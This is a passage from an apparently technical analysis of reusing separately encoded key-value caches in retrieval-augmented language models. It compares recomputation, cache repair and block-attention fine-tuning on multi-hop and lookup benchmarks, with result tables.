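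| MultiHop-RAG | 68.3 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 64.3 | 66.1 | 65.3 |
| TriviaQA (single facts) | 80.5 | 73.5 | 77.3 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 82.3 |

Recomputing 10% of the tokens removes the whole loss on TriviaQA but only 42% of the loss on MuSiQue, where recomputing 60% removes 82%. MuSiQue's chained questions seem to need much more recomputation than lookups do, which supports the view that 15% was too little. The reason may be the missing links, or that even small remaining errors compound over several hops. MultiHop-RAG doesn't fit this pattern, since its questions also draw on several articles, yet recomputing 10% removes 83% of the loss.

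CacheRepair recovers more than 70% of the loss on all four datasets, while KV Packet recovers 22% on MuSiQue, 29% on HotpotQA and a little over half on the other two. This gap may mean that documents need to exchange information, or CacheRepair may just be better at imitating ordinary caches, since it has 93 million trained parameters for this model and KV Packet has 16 trained vectors. CacheRepair is also far ahead on TriviaQA, where an exchange should hardly matter. On Qwen2.5-14B, KV Packet recovers a larger share of the loss on MuSiQue (36%) than on TriviaQA (25%), the reverse of what we would expect if missing links between documents caused the loss.

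The gain from CacheRepair also depends on the number of blocks. Wang and colleagues split the same MuSiQue prompts into 4 or 16 blocks for Qwen2.5-3B. CacheRepair gained only 0.4 points over alignment with 4 blocks (95% interval −3.0 to 3.7), but 11.2 points with 16. Splitting the prompts into 4 blocks removes about 75% of the links between document tokens, and splitting them into 16 removes 94%. If missing links were the main problem, CacheRepair should have had plenty to restore even with 4 blocks.

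### Where the stored vectors go wrong

Wang and colleagues also measured how far the separate caches were from the joint ones. They divided the typical error by the typical size of the joint vectors, so 0 means an exact match. They compared the usual CacheRepair network with a version whose mask stops information from passing between blocks, both after two rounds of training. Each cell gives the key error, then the value error, for Qwen2.5-3B on MuSiQue.

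| Caches | First block | First 8 tokens of later blocks | Rest of later blocks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | .007 / .027 | .310 / .604 | .182 / .339 | .146 |
| Repaired, with exchange | .011 / .030 | .148 / .469 | .095 / .290 | .246 |
| Repaired, without exchange | .115 / .157 | .191 / .503 | .126 / .310 | .013 |

Before repair, errors are about 1.7 times as large at the start of a block as in the rest of it. Sinks explain the peak at the start, but not why the errors continue throughout the block, in the same layers, in all three models that Wang and colleagues examined.

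Without the exchange, F1 collapses to .013, which Wang and colleagues take as support for passing information between blocks. But the unrepaired caches score far higher, so the network must have damaged them. The damage is visible in the first block, whose cache was almost exact before the version without exchange multiplied its key error by about sixteen. That block also contains the opening of the chat prompt, which every later step depends on. Wang and colleagues think this damage may explain the collapse but haven't isolated it as the cause.

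In the later blocks, the version without exchange achieves 59% to 75% of the full version's error reduction, which is more than one would expect from its F1, although it receives no information from the other documents. Much of the correctable difference between joint and separate caches must therefore be predictable from the block alone. This part would be the general effect of having any text in front of the block, whatever its content. Only the rest can depend on what the other documents contain, but even a small difference may matter a great deal for the answer if it links Ferreira to her film.

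### Training while the documents stay apart

Fine-tuning offers another test, because it can get the model used to separately encoded documents while keeping them isolated. Block-Attention fine-tunes a model with a mask that stops each passage from attending to the others. In an early version of the work, *Block-Attention for Efficient RAG*, Sun, Wang and Lan (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on questions from TriviaQA and 2Wiki, with ten retrieved passages per question. The training data did not include NaturalQuestions or HotpotQA. They trained the comparison model on the same data with ordinary joint encoding.

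| Dataset | Joint | Separate, before block training | Separate, after it | After it, without position alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (lookup) | 72.8 | 62.7 | 73.0 | 70.8 |
| NaturalQuestions (lookup) | 55.7 | 43.3 | 56.2 | 52.9 |
| 2Wiki (multi-hop) | 73.4 | 48.1 | 73.3 | 66.8 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 69.5 | 39.6 | 68.5 | 61.4 |
| Average over all questions | 67.9 | 48.0 | 68.4 | 63.9 |

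Before block training, encoding passages separately lowers multi-hop accuracy by 25 to 30 points and lookup accuracy by 10 to 12. After training, almost all of the lost accuracy returns. HotpotQA regains 28.9 of its 29.9 lost points, even though the model still encodes each passage without attending to the others. These questions therefore don't require the model to combine the passages before it processes the question, at least if it has been trained this way.

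The last column shows the effect of overlapping positions alone. Omitting the alignment lowers scores by 2 to 3 points on lookups and about 7 on multi-hop questions. The documents are equally isolated with and without alignment, so omitting it removes no links, yet it again lowers scores more on multi-hop questions.

An answer could be up to 200 tokens long and counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, so the model had room to write out the bridge before the name.

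Shi and colleagues obtained much worse results with the published Block-Attention recipe. On average, the tuned models recovered .56 of the gap on scientific papers, .55 on single documents and .30 on multi-hop questions. This was hardly better than alignment alone, except on multi-hop questions. Tuning also lowered scores under joint encoding for four of the five models. On multi-hop questions, joint F1 fell by .39 for Llama-3.1-8B, .33 for Qwen3-4B and .17 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-14B lost .08, on scientific papers only, and Qwen3-8B lost nothing.

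After tuning, a model may score as well with separate encoding as with joint encoding because separate encoding has improved or because joint encoding has got worse. The documents added less than .10 F1 for the tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on multi-hop questions, so separate encoding had little benefit to lose. Shi and colleagues therefore compared every tuned model with the original model's scores.

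Sun and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by training the comparison model on the same data. Scoring may also explain some of the disagreement, though nobody has checked. Token-level F1 penalizes long answers, and a model trained on full sentences written by GPT-4 may have started to give longer ones.

KVLink also adds trained tokens between the blocks, and these tokens can attend to earlier text. But most of its benefit on lookups came without them, as its NaturalQuestions results showed.

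### Fine-tuning and recomputation together

If tuning and CacheBlend fix different problems, their gains should add up. Tachibana and colleagues combined them on Llama-3.1-8B, using ten retrieved passages and counting an answer as correct if it contained the right name. Their baseline had ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Under joint encoding, the block-tuned model scored within a point of this baseline on all four datasets.

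| Dataset | Joint | Separate | Separate, 15% recomputed | Block-tuned | Block-tuned, 15% recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 79.5 | 42.0 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| HotpotQA | 78.0 | 42.2 | 66.1 | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| NaturalQuestions | 62.6 | 41.9 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| TriviaQA | 77.3 | 63.1 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 75.2 |

The gains mostly overlap. Recomputation adds 23.9 points on HotpotQA for the ordinary model but only 2.5 once the model has had block tuning. Since tuning leaves the documents isolated, most of what CacheBlend achieves here doesn't require an exchange between them. This gives a rough division of the loss:

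| Dataset | Total loss | Removed by block tuning | Further removed by recomputation | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 37.5 | 26.8 (71%) | 2.0 (5%) | 8.7 (23%) |
| HotpotQA | 35.8 | 27.9 (78%) | 2.5 (7%) | 5.4 (15%) |
| NaturalQuestions | 20.7 | 15.2 (73%) | 1.0 (5%) | 4.5 (22%) |
| TriviaQA | 14.2 | 11.4 (80%) | 0.7 (5%) | 2.1 (15%) |

Tuning removes nearly the same share of the loss on multi-hop questions as on lookups. It should have removed a smaller share on multi-hop questions if missing links caused a large extra loss there. After tuning, the multi-hop datasets still lose more points than the lookup datasets, 5 to 9 compared with 2 to 5. Missing links could explain at most those 5 to 9 points in this experiment, unless tuning also taught the model to link passages at question time. The adapted Llama model in the Graph-KV study had a similar remaining loss, mostly on chained questions.

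The experimental set-up probably inflated the total loss in the first column. Tachibana and colleagues put two separator tokens between the blocks and set the tokens' stored vectors to zero, to match existing software. No model produces such vectors, and the largest errors that CacheBlend removed came mainly from these separators and the sinks.

On RULER's artificial tasks, the gains overlap less. These are the scores for prompts of 4,000 tokens:

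| Task | Joint | Separate | Separate, 15% recomputed | Block-tuned | Block-tuned, 15% recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one number among others | 99.9 | 79.6 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Return every number under one label | 100.0 | 43.0 | 56.8 | 53.1 | 56.1 |
| Follow a chain of variables | 100.0 | 31.8 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 70.8 |

On the chain-of-variables task, tuning adds 20 points, recomputation adds 21, and the two together add 39. Recomputation seems to supply something that tuning doesn't, and links between blocks are the obvious candidate. But the task of returning every number under a label needs no such links, and it improves by only 13 points with both repairs. So a large loss that remains after both repairs doesn't prove that links are missing.

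Block tuning alone barely helps on very long prompts. When blocks were encoded separately, the model found 98.7% of single planted facts at 4,000 tokens but none at 124,000 tokens (about 250 blocks), even though each fact was complete within its block. At the longer length, block tuning raised accuracy to only 3.2%, while recomputing 15% of the tokens raised it to 93.3%. For chains of variables at 124,000 tokens, the same recomputation reached 35.0% without tuning and 57.1% with it, compared with 74.5% under joint encoding.
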